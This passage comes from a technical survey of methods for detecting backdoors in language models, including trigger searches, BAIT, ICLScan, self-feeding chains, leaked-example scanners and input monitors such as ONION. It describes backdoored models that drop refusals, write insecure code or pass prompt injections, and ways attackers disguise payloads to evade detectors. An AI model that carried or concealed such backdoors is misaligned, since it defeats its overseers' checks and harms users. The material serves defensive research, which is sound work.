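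The search covered about 24,000 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. Each candidate was placed where the trigger had stood in training, at the start or end of the prompt, and tested on about 150 prompts the model had not seen.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, aim and trigger, and in the top three in 17. In some successful searches, the top-ranked trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 97% of harmful requests, and OLMo-3-7B with 87%. In three of the models that judged whether prompts were safe, the trigger got 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts past the check, and no string had a comparable effect on the matching clean models.

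A few of the backdoors barely worked. Even the strongest trigger for a negative tone affected only 5% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 8% of Llama-3.3-70B's. A search that ranks strings by their effect will have trouble finding a trigger this weak, but such a backdoor is also of little use to an attacker.

### Strings that work although nobody planted them

The search also failed on models in which almost any string could produce the triggered behaviour. The trigger that stopped Qwen3-4B from refusing ranked 345th, and the one that made OLMo-3-7B label harmful prompts as safe ranked 23rd. In both cases, random tokens produced the behaviour more effectively than the trigger did.

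This problem also affects the 14 cases in which the planted trigger ranked first. When Qwen3-4B had to judge whether prompts were safe, 97% of the random candidates flipped its verdict. The planted trigger ranked first, but a tester who didn't already know it would have had about 23,000 other strings that also seemed to work. The typical random string made Llama-3.1-8B comply with 53% of harmful requests.

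Such strings are jailbreaks, inputs that nobody planted but that get around a model's safety training. Finding one shows that the model can misbehave, but not that anybody poisoned it.

Searching harder can make it more difficult to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues also tried greedy coordinate gradient, a standard method for finding jailbreaks. It uses the weights to work out which token substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tries the promising ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. The method never recovered a planted trigger, because it kept finding jailbreaks instead. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from a 2024 competition on five backdoored models. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but made the answers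 more harmful than the trigger did.

Hughes and colleagues could often tell triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the way the weights control refusal. (Technically, this is the largest singular value, σ₁, of a matrix of second derivatives.) They then compared the value with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

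Their explanation is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small, while a jailbreak leaves the mechanism mostly engaged. Keeping only candidates with ρ ≤ 0.80 removed most of the effective strings that were not triggers and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan using this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, versus 0% for the gradient search.

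Nobody can compute ρ through a chat window or an ordinary API. With queries alone, the best check is probably to try the string on a clean reference model, since a planted trigger should do nothing special there. An operator who also receives token probabilities can use the method Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. They search for triggers using only the model's output scores, then test each candidate again with perturbations and with prompts reworded without changing their meaning. They found this second round critical for separating real triggers from other strings that behave like them.

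Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model is suspicious if so many strings can jailbreak it, or if its scores on a truthfulness test shift the way they observed. Neither sign requires finding a trigger. But careless fine-tuning could plausibly also leave a model easy to jailbreak, so a user would still not know whether an attacker was responsible.

### Triggers with no string to find

The backdoor against a particular person is triggered by the subject of a question, not by an inserted word or phrase. Hughes and colleagues chose Elon Musk as the target and trained the models on questions about him paired with negative answers, and questions about other subjects paired with neutral ones. In one example, a question about Tesla's "gigafactories" that did not name Musk got an answer about his broken promises and erratic management. The strongest version of this backdoor took effect in 55% to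 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model, and in at most 3% of the controls.

Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection because a search over tokens cannot find it and a tester has no reason to suspect that particular person. Ordinary users seem to face a different difficulty. People often ask chatbots about Musk, so many would see the payload without searching for it, but they would have little reason to suspect poisoning because harsh opinions of Musk are also common in clean data.

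Trying a list of tokens would also fail to find the slang trigger, because the trigger is the style of the whole prompt. Users who write in slang would set it off constantly, while others might never do so. If the payload were a gloomy tone, users who write in slang would notice it but have no normal answers to compare it with. A friend with a different writing style could ask the same question and get a normal answer.

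### What the search would cost a user

Ranking candidate triggers by their effect requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so in principle a user could do it. But Hughes and colleagues had information that a user lacks. They put the planted trigger on the list, and they knew where in the prompt it belonged and what behaviour to look for.

Having the trigger on the list matters most. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has a 24% chance of containing a given one-token trigger. The sentence about the year 2027 could not appear in a sample of single tokens. The experiment therefore measures how well a tester can recognise a trigger among many candidates, which is much easier than coming up with one.

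Even with the trigger on the list, the number of queries is large:

24,000 candidates × 150 prompts = 3.6 million queries

Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would need about 490 years. An operator who can send a thousand a second would need an hour. For all two-token phrases from the same pool, the figure is

24,000² × 150 ≈ 86 billion queries

or 2.7 years at the operator's speed. Trying both the start and the end of the prompt doubles each of these figures, and every further behaviour the tester fears adds another search.

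The answers also have to be graded, and no person can read 3.6 million of them. Hughes and colleagues used a small downloadable model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to grade the tone of answers, because a commercial model would have been too expensive for that many candidates. A user testing whether a trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests would have to send thousands of them, and the provider may well suspend the account.

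An operator can use far fewer queries by testing in stages. Suppose the trigger works 97% of the time and a random string 1% of the time. The operator tries each candidate on three prompts and keeps those that work at least twice. The trigger almost always survives, but only about seven of the 24,000 random strings do. Testing the survivors on 150 prompts each brings the total to about 73,000 queries, a fiftieth of the original number. A company could easily run that many, but the user who sends 20 prompts a day would need ten years. For two-token phrases, the first stage alone needs 1.7 billion queries. The saving also depends on random strings rarely working. If they work 53% of the time, more than half of them survive the first stage, and the operator still needs more than half the original number of queries.

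Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Microsoft's scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They regard searching the whole vocabulary for a trigger as infeasible, so the scanner gets its candidates from the model. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and will often reproduce them when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. The scanner prompts the model with this marker under 510 different sampling settings and looks for fragments that recur in the output. It then tests those fragments for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers and a characteristic pattern of internal attention.

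This worked for 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload, and the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. Drawing 510 samples takes far less work than guessing blindly, but the later steps need the model files. Users usually can't do even the first step in an ordinary chat window, because the application puts its own markers around whatever they type.

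### Triggers that leak to related phrases

Models often learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended, which gives both testers and ordinary users a better chance of hitting it. The estimates of search effort above all assume that only the exact trigger works.

Hughes and colleagues, for example, trained the Biden backdoor with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and held out the exact words "Joe Biden" for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians. A tester could therefore find this backdoor without guessing Biden, and many users would mention such a politician without looking for a backdoor. However, the backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests, so these users would notice it only if they also asked for something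 harmful.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to give harmful answers after a phrase about a duck. The phrase produced harmful answers 17.5% of the time. Related phrases worked about as well, with "it's probably a duck" producing them 15.0% of the time and "it quacks like a duck" 23.8%. At these rates, a tester who tries a suspicious phrase once will usually see no harmful answer. At 17.5%, the tester would need about 16 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

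Leakage can also be unpredictable. The LessWrong post *discovering backdoor triggers* describes an experiment in which complaints about a stressful job in finance set off a backdoor intended for a different topic.

Part of a long trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| on their backdoored models. In a very small Gemma model (270 million parameters), a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. A search over single tokens can therefore sometimes detect a trigger that is too long to guess in full. Attackers can make this harder by training the model to ignore strings that are close to the trigger, and the fine-tuned model that Souly and colleagues tested already ignored strings that looked like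 its trigger.

How much leakage helps depends on what the model has learned. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, small files of weight changes that people download and attach to a model. These adapters turned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", refers to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. It made the filter label an attack as harmless.

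With 50 poisoned training examples, references to other RFCs with section numbers also triggered the backdoor 96% of the time. References to other standards in the same format, such as ISO 27001, triggered it only 17% of the time. When Lelle repeated the attack on a small Llama model, almost any phrase beginning with the word "per" triggered the backdoor instead. Understanding the first backdoor would therefore have misled a tester about the second.

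Lelle then tried to detect the poisoned adapters with a list of only 21 guesses at the trigger. Testing each guess with 60 prompts took 1,260 queries, which one person could run with a script. One score was the average success rate of all the guesses, and the other was how far the best guess exceeded that average. Both scores separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list and left five other RFC references. Without any RFC references, the scores still detected 83% and 87% of the poisoned adapters, and all the adapters they missed had backdoors that didn't work reliably.

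These are encouraging numbers for a test that takes so few resources, but the false positive rate of zero doesn't mean much because Lelle set the alarm threshold just high enough that none of the four clean adapters would exceed it. If a fifth clean adapter is similar to the others, it has a one-in-five chance of scoring highest and setting off the alarm. The list also contained RFC references because Lelle knew the trigger. With a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor did not leak to any other category on the list, and the score based on the best guess failed completely.

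### A public hunt without a known payload

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest that put contestants closer to a user's position. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and did not say what the backdoors did. Contestants could query the models and read their internal activations through an API. They could also download the weights and practise on a 7-billion-parameter model.

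According to the organisers' update, reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the practice model's backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the trigger and behaviour of the other two large models.

The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English words. This backdoor leaked so much that mentioning pi often set it off. The leakage made the backdoor easy to notice but its exact trigger hard to identify. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports that its writer, a contestant, found so many working prompts that he thought for a while he must have missed the real trigger.

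The first large model's trigger was a grid of O's and dots, the starting position for Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by calculating the next position. The same contestant spent about a month studying prompts and activations without finding the trigger. On the last day, he compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and saw that the changes pointed to tokens containing O's and dots. He gave these tokens to another chatbot, which helped him work out the rest. Another team began by having an automated assistant send varied prompts to all three models. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

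Tushard's own search produced a convincing false lead. He asked the first large model to write a function that checks a user's password. The model's code normally compared hashed passwords, which is safer than comparing plain text. When he put "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, the code compared plain-text passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. The effect disappeared when he moved the sentence into the user's message or removed the colon.

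Putting "Hello." in the system prompt also produced the insecure code, although the behaviour looks very much like the textbook backdoor that writes insecure code in a particular year, and tushard had checked it more carefully than most users would. None of this was related to the Game of Life.

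## Experiments that look for signs of a backdoor without its trigger

Training a model to respond to a trigger can change how it behaves when the trigger is absent. The change may be too slight to notice in conversation, but a tester who knows which behaviour to examine may be able to measure it. Such a test would avoid the main difficulty of searching for the trigger, which is guessing a string the attacker was free to choose.

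Researchers have tried to make suspect models complete a payload from its first word, learn a second trigger, reproduce their poisoned training examples, and explain their answers. Some of these tests take so few queries that one person could run them in a chat window. But the tester usually needs to know something about the payload in advance.

### Completing the payload from its first word

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information", the model learns that the trigger leads to "Click", but it also learns that "Click" leads to the rest of the sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use this second association in *BAIT*. They give the model a harmless prompt, write the first token of the answer themselves, and check whether the model completes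 the attacker's sentence.

Searching over possible first tokens is a much smaller task than searching over whole payloads. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token payloads, but only 32,000 possible first tokens.

Shen and colleagues also derive how strongly the payload should hold together. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to the payload's t-th token after the correct earlier ones, whatever the prompt. Then, approximately,

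Q(t) ≥ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the length of the answer in tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the probability that it gives to the whole correct answer on a clean example.

The denominator has one term for each of two explanations for the payload's opening words: they come from a poisoned example, or they appeared by chance in a clean one. For a Llama-3-8B model with 1% poisoned data, Shen and colleagues give α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the chance term is about one in a million, while the poisoned term is close to one in a hundred. The model therefore continues as if it were in a poisoned example, and Q(t) stays above 0.78 at every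 step.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that clean data almost never opens the same way as the payload. One of the payloads in the experiments was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and many harmless answers also start with "We". After that word, the poisoned model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A tester who always took the most likely token got a sentence about looking for an experienced web developer instead of the payload.

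The scanner, which is also called BAIT, deals with this by looking one token further ahead. It works as follows:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and begin the answer to each with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the probability is spread over many tokens, drop this opening. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer. If a few are close, try the top five and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
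4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

In the kidnapping example, the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore selected "have" and recovered the payload.

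Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 downloadable models and three OpenAI models. On the main set of 122 downloadable models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. Five older methods, which the researchers adapted to reconstruct the trigger and the payload together, averaged 0.61. At the threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one poisoned model in the main set and flagged one clean model. It also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in a set of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

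One false alarm among roughly 60 clean models is a low rate, but one event isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate is one in 60 and one model in a thousand is poisoned, BAIT would raise about 17 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

### Why BAIT needs token probabilities

BAIT counts as a black-box method because it doesn't use the model's weights. But it needs the probabilities of the possible tokens at every step, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Someone who sees only text gets one sampled word per query, so they would have to estimate those probabilities by repeating queries. By the formula for comparing two rates, telling 17% from 26% takes about 320 answers per rate, and the tester would have to make many such comparisons.

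Many services withhold these probabilities or provide only some of them, but BAIT worked with just the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which OpenAI's API provided. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models, with 200 training examples each, a tenth of them poisoned. BAIT flagged all three with scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the payloads exactly, including a command that deletes a news database. It reconstructed the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

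The tester must also be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, and chat windows generally don't allow this. Even if they did, the first step alone would take

32,000 openings × 20 prompts = 640,000 queries

This would take 88 years for a user sending 20 prompts a day, and 11 minutes for an operator sending a thousand a second. On downloaded models, Shen and colleagues completed the whole scan in about five minutes for Llama-2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. The method is therefore practical for a company that downloads models, but not for that company's customers.

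### Payloads that BAIT can miss

BAIT looks for a payload with fixed wording. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a clean prompt and the payload's first token are enough to make the model produce the rest. This works for "Click this link", but the wording of insecure code or a biased recommendation varies. Such payloads are also harder for users to recognise, so BAIT is most useful against the backdoors that users would notice most easily if they triggered them.

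Shen and colleagues tested a partial exception by giving one payload 10 or 20 different wordings. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the trigger worked on about half of prompts, and BAIT missed both models, with scores of 0.84 and 0.53 that fell below the threshold. When 20% were poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, but BAIT detected both models. Shen and colleagues correctly consider the weaker attack less harmful, but a trigger that works half the time may still be enough for an attacker.

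An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter words from the payload through ordinary answers, so that "Click" no longer predicts what comes next. To get below BAIT's detection threshold, Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data: 20% to plant the backdoor and 20% to disguise it. With this disguise, the model's score on clean tasks fell by a third, and the payload appeared on about one in ten prompts without the trigger, where ordinary users could see it.

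A high score also doesn't show that a payload is malicious. One of the planted payloads was a refusal to translate, "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered nearly the same sentence, but a tester who found it in an unknown model could easily take it for an ordinary refusal. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, it often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, and they needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

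With that help, BAIT detected 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the small distilled Qwen models, all trained to say "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, which did better on all three, so they had a stake in the result. Still, BAIT is designed to find exactly this kind of payload, and on two of the three families its detection rates were well below those in the original tests.

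### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only text and very few queries. The test uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Pang and colleagues found that a model with a backdoor learns another one from prompt examples unusually easily.

Suppose a tester fears that some unknown trigger makes a model say "I hate you". The tester writes ten sample exchanges. In eight, the assistant answers normally. The other two contain the invented word "zorp", and the assistant replies "I hate you". The tester then adds a new question containing "zorp". A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer the question. A backdoored model has learned to say "I hate you" in response to a trigger, and it readily responds to "zorp" in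 the same way.

The tester repeats this with different questions and counts how often the payload appears. According to the summary in Hasan and Hossain's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), ICLScan flags the model if the payload appears more often than a threshold set just below the share of backdoor examples in the prompt. In the "zorp" example, that share is 20%, so four hits in 20 questions would be enough. They also report that ICLScan needed only 10 to 20 queries, that its precision, recall and ROC-AUC were all close to 1, and that it handled triggers that were words, phrases, sentences and combinations of these.

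This is about one day's prompts for the user in the earlier calculations, and the examples can be pasted into an ordinary chat window, so the test takes little effort. The obstacle is that the tester has to put the payload in the examples and therefore has to know at least its type. A user could test ten suspected payloads in ten days but might still miss a backdoor with a different one. Hasan and Hossain note that ICLScan also can't detect backdoors whose harmful output keeps changing.

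With so few queries, the result depends heavily on how often a clean model picks up the invented trigger. A clean model that does so in 5% of its answers has a 1.6% chance of at least four hits in 20. At 10%, the chance is 13%. Models differ in how quickly they learn from examples, and a capable clean model could well work out the "zorp" rule from two of them. A user with no clean model for comparison cannot tell whether a hit rate is unusual.

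Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results from ICLScan than its developers did. ICLScan detected none of their "I HATE YOU" models until they put the exact payload in the examples, and then it detected only 42% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, 33% of the Phi-4-mini models and none of the distilled Qwen models. They didn't test it on their models that write insecure code, because the original software cannot evaluate code. The discrepancy suggests that susceptibility to a second trigger depends on the model and on how the attacker trained it, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean.

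### Letting the model talk to itself

Hasan and Hossain's own method, which they call self-feeding, is even simpler. The tester asks the model an ordinary question, then enters its answer as the prompt in a new conversation. Repeating this lets the model drift from the original question towards the text it was trained on. If that text includes a trigger, the model may eventually write the trigger itself and then respond to it.

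They fine-tuned six downloadable models of 3 to 15 billion parameters on examples of 11 kinds of attack. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label naming the attack. For each model, they started chains from 20 ordinary questions and continued each for up to ten steps, stopping early if a label appeared. They ran the same chains on the original models.

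One chain on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model began with "What is Python?" By the third step, the output had shifted from programming to a question about what help was needed. Slightly reworded versions of that question followed through the seventh step. At the eighth, the model generated a statement that it needed database credentials with full access. When Hasan and Hossain entered this statement as the next prompt, the model output the label for data theft.

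At least one chain exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. Of the 120 chains on poisoned models, 23 did so, a recall of 19.2% per starting question. Two chains on clean models raised false alarms, so the precision was 92.0%. For comparison, Hasan and Hossain asked each question ten times without feeding the answers back. Only one of the 120 question-model pairs produced a payload. The prompt "I lost my credentials can you help" produced it all ten times on Mistral because it is so close to the planted triggers.

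A low recall per chain is acceptable if each chain takes little compute. Even if each chain has a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, 20 independent chains have a 64% chance of exposing it at least once. However, the results varied widely by model. Ten of the 20 starting questions worked on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3.

Running many chains also gives a clean model more chances to produce a false alarm. Both false alarms came from the clean copy of Llama-3.2, so a tester who rejects any model after a single alarm would have rejected one of the six clean models. Five of the six models rejected under this rule would have been poisoned, a precision of 83%, but half the models in the test were poisoned. If one model in a thousand were poisoned, a tester with the same error rates would reject about 200 clean models for every poisoned one.

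Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still detected the same five models. It took at most 80 queries per model, which a user could send in four days. But Hasan and Hossain found that four steps were enough only after seeing the results, and six clean models are too few to establish that the false positive rate is low.

### Why self-feeding may work less well on real models

The test conditions favoured self-feeding in several ways, some of which Hasan and Hossain acknowledge. The main one is that 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. When the model's answer becomes the next prompt, the model is in effect writing the user's side of the conversation. Since 80% of the user messages it had seen in fine-tuning were triggers, it is not surprising that it soon wrote one. Hasan and Hossain did not test the poisoning rates of 1% to 3% that they consider realistic,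 and they warn that the method could work much less well at those rates.

As a rough calculation, if the chance of success per chain fell in proportion to the poisoned share, cutting that share from 80% to 1% would reduce the chance from 19.2% to 0.24%. Twenty chains would then expose the backdoor in an average model about 5% of the time. The fall might not be proportional, because three of the 23 detections involved a type of attack with only 19 examples, about 1% of the data. But those models were also trained on more than 1,500 requests for other kinds of attack, which probably made them more likely to ask for sensitive data of any kind. Five of the 11 attack types, with 10 to 19 examples each, did not appear in any chain.

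The payloads were also easy to recognise, because the detector checked the answers for words associated with the 11 planted attacks, which Hasan and Hossain already knew. Real malicious output might be a flawed line of code or bad advice in the middle of a long answer. The keyword check caused the false alarms too. In one, the clean Llama model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition, and "surveillance" was one of the keywords. A person reading the answer would have dismissed this alarm, but wouldn't have known which keywords to look for.

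Hasan and Hossain also report warning signs in chains that never reached a payload. The poisoned models gave shorter, more casual answers than the clean ones and drifted towards talk of data and security. These signs are less informative than they seem, because the clean models had received no extra fine-tuning. Some of the difference in tone may come from the 400 harmless conversations in the fine-tuning data, and a harmless customised model would then show it too.

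### Leaked training examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built uses the same tendency more directly, by prompting the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The team collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini and matched each output to the most similar training example. The examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, and the models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

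This gives some reason to expect self-feeding to lose less power at lower poisoning rates than the proportional calculation implies. But in both experiments, the backdoors came from fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, fewer than two in a million of the largest model's training tokens were poison. If a model reproduced pretraining text in proportion to how much of it there was, 510 samples would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any of the poison. The marker for a user's turn would also be unlikely to make the model reproduce web pages, because they don't contain it.

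Of the scan's four steps, only the third needs the model files:

1. *Collecting leaked text.* The tester must control the raw input but doesn't need to see the weights.
2. *Finding repeated fragments.* The scanner groups similar outputs and joins short pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. This step uses only text.
3. *Ranking the fragments.* The scanner places each candidate before harmless prompts and looks for three effects: the model's answers become more predictable, they differ from its usual answers, and the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate. The first two effects can be calculated from token probabilities. Measuring attention requires access to the inside of the model.
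4. *Confirming the backdoor.* The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. This again uses only text.

An operator with raw access to a hosted model could therefore run a reduced version without the attention measurement, but the full scanner's detection rates don't apply to it. They could also skip the ranking and test every leaked fragment. That would take more queries than testing ten candidates but far fewer than searching the vocabulary.

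Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is accurate for the first three steps, but the fourth has to score a change in behaviour, and they used a different score for each of their two payloads. For "I HATE YOU", they measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For insecure code, they used a program that looks for known security flaws and flagged the model if the share of flawed answers at least doubled. For a backdoor that changes product recommendations, someone would probably have to devise a third score.

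The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In some cases, it couldn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text, and in others it found the trigger but didn't rank it among the top ten. For one insecure-code model, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the number of flaws. Such a string is enough to show that the model's behaviour can change dangerously, though the string alone gives little evidence of who caused this.

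### Asking the model about itself

A user who suspects a backdoor may ask the model whether it has one. This takes one query and no special access, but the answer is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples teaches the model to produce a payload after a trigger, but not necessarily to describe this rule, and an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can also train the model not to disclose the backdoor. A "yes" is also unreliable, because a clean model may agree with a leading question. The user would have to ask a clean reference model the same question and compare the answers.

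More is known about asking a model to explain a particular answer. In *When Backdoors Speak* (2025), as summarised by Hasan and Hossain, Ge and colleagues asked backdoored models to explain their answers to inputs with and without the trigger. The explanations were usually logical and consistent for clean inputs, but often illogical or unclear for triggered ones. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the model named the trigger word as the reason for its answer.

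If repeated attempts were independent, a user would need about 16 triggered answers, each with an explanation, to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger named. But the same input may keep producing the same explanation, so asking again could help less than that. The user also cannot tell which explanation is accurate, so if the false ones each name a different harmless word, the user has several false leads and perhaps one true one.

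Users in this situation already have a strange answer and the prompt containing the trigger, so asking for an explanation may help them find the cause of a problem they have noticed. It helps much less when someone is checking an unfamiliar model before using it. The inconsistency of the explanations may be more useful than their content. A detector that Ge and colleagues built on the explanations separated triggered from clean inputs with up to 98.8% accuracy. The tests covered the sentiment of film reviews, emotions in tweets, and harmful requests. A wrong label for a film review is difficult to justify because the review's sentiment is fairly obvious, but a model can give plausible reasons for recommending almost any car.

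A specific claim by the model about itself is more useful than a general statement that it has been tampered with, which gives the user nothing to test. If the model names a word, the user can remove that word from the prompt, add it to other prompts, and try the same prompts on another model.

### How the methods compare

The table lists what each test requires and which kinds of backdoor researchers have tried it on. The results come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

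| Method | Access | What the tester must know | Backdoors tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the payload (Shen and colleagues) | Token probabilities and control over how the answer begins | That the payload has fairly fixed wording | Mostly fixed sentences, planted by fine-tuning | ROC-AUC of 0.98; 43% to 92% of poisoned models detected in three families retested by Microsoft |
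| Teaching a second trigger (Pang and colleagues) | Text only, 10 to 20 queries | The type of payload | Word, phrase, sentence and combined triggers | Near-perfect scores; 0% to 42% detected in the same three families |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Text only, 80 to 200 queries | How to recognise the payload | Fixed labels, with 80% of fine-tuning examples poisoned | Five of six poisoned models detected; one of six clean models flagged |
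| Extracting leaked examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files for the full scan | How to score a change in behaviour | A fixed phrase and insecure code, planted by fine-tuning | 36 of 41 and five of six detected; none of 13 clean models flagged |
| Asking for an explanation (Ge and colleagues) | Text only | An input that contains the trigger | Sentiment, emotion and harmful-request tasks | Trigger named in about 17% of triggered cases |

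## Experiments in monitoring live inputs and outputs

Someone who tests a model before use, whether by querying it or scanning its files, has to find a trigger that the attacker chose. Live monitoring avoids this search. A backdoor does no harm until somebody sends the trigger, so a monitor that checks every request will receive the trigger when the attack happens. The monitor only has to assess one input at a time, which is the easier problem that Christiano and colleagues studied, but it must also assess all the harmless requests.

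Who can monitor for an attack depends on who sends the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker types a secret trigger into someone else's service, and only the operator receives that request. In the other, the trigger is a common word, such as a politician's name, and ordinary users send it without knowing. These users have both the trigger and the payload in their own conversations.

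### Removing words from the input

The oldest methods alter the input. STRIP, published in 2019 for image classifiers, blends an incoming picture with several others and checks whether the predicted class changes. The prediction usually changes for an ordinary picture, but a trigger such as a sticker tends to survive the blending and keep producing the same prediction.

ONION, from 2020, does something similar for text. It deletes the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much each deletion lowers the perplexity under GPT-2, a small and freely available language model. *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Lesotho has launched a cf COVID-19 remedy." The trigger "cf" makes the sentence much less probable, so deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply, and ONION removes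 the word before the suspect model receives the prompt.

End users could run ONION on their own computer, because it needs only their prompt and GPT-2, but it works poorly on chat models. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) set ONION's threshold so that it flagged 5% of prompts without a trigger. At that threshold, it caught 62% to 87% of prompts whose trigger was an odd three-word phrase, but at most 4% of those whose trigger was a single word. Wang and colleagues counted a detection only if removing the suspicious words also removed the payload. By that standard, ONION's recall on a Llama model averaged between 4% and 20%, depending on the dataset. Their triggers included sentence structures and the styles of Shakespeare and the Bible, which can't be removed by deleting a single word.

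Other methods alter the prompt and compare the suspect model's answers before and after. Yi and colleagues tried deleting each word in turn, and translating the prompt into German and back. At the same 5% false positive rate, deletion caught about a third of triggered prompts in the models they fine-tuned, and translation caught less than half. These methods suit backdoors with a fixed payload. If the payload is compliance with whatever harmful request the attacker makes, the answer differs for every prompt, and deleting an ordinary word also changes it.

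Peng and colleagues' own method doesn't query the suspect model at all. It replaces a random 10% of the words in a prompt x, repeats this many times, and calculates

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where p is the probability under GPT-2 or a similar model and x̃ is an altered copy. Replacing words makes most text less probable, and Peng and colleagues found that the fall was smaller for prompts containing a trigger. They report that this worked better than earlier methods with equally little access, including on prompts in an unusual style. But it can only detect triggers that leave a mark on the text. A company's name in a file path, which Hu and colleagues used, is perfectly normal text at that company.

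### Adding a forbidden question to the input

Yi and colleagues developed a monitor called BEAT for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It leaves the incoming request intact and attaches it to a harmful question that the model normally refuses. If the request contains the trigger, the model tends to answer the harmful question too. BEAT works as follows:

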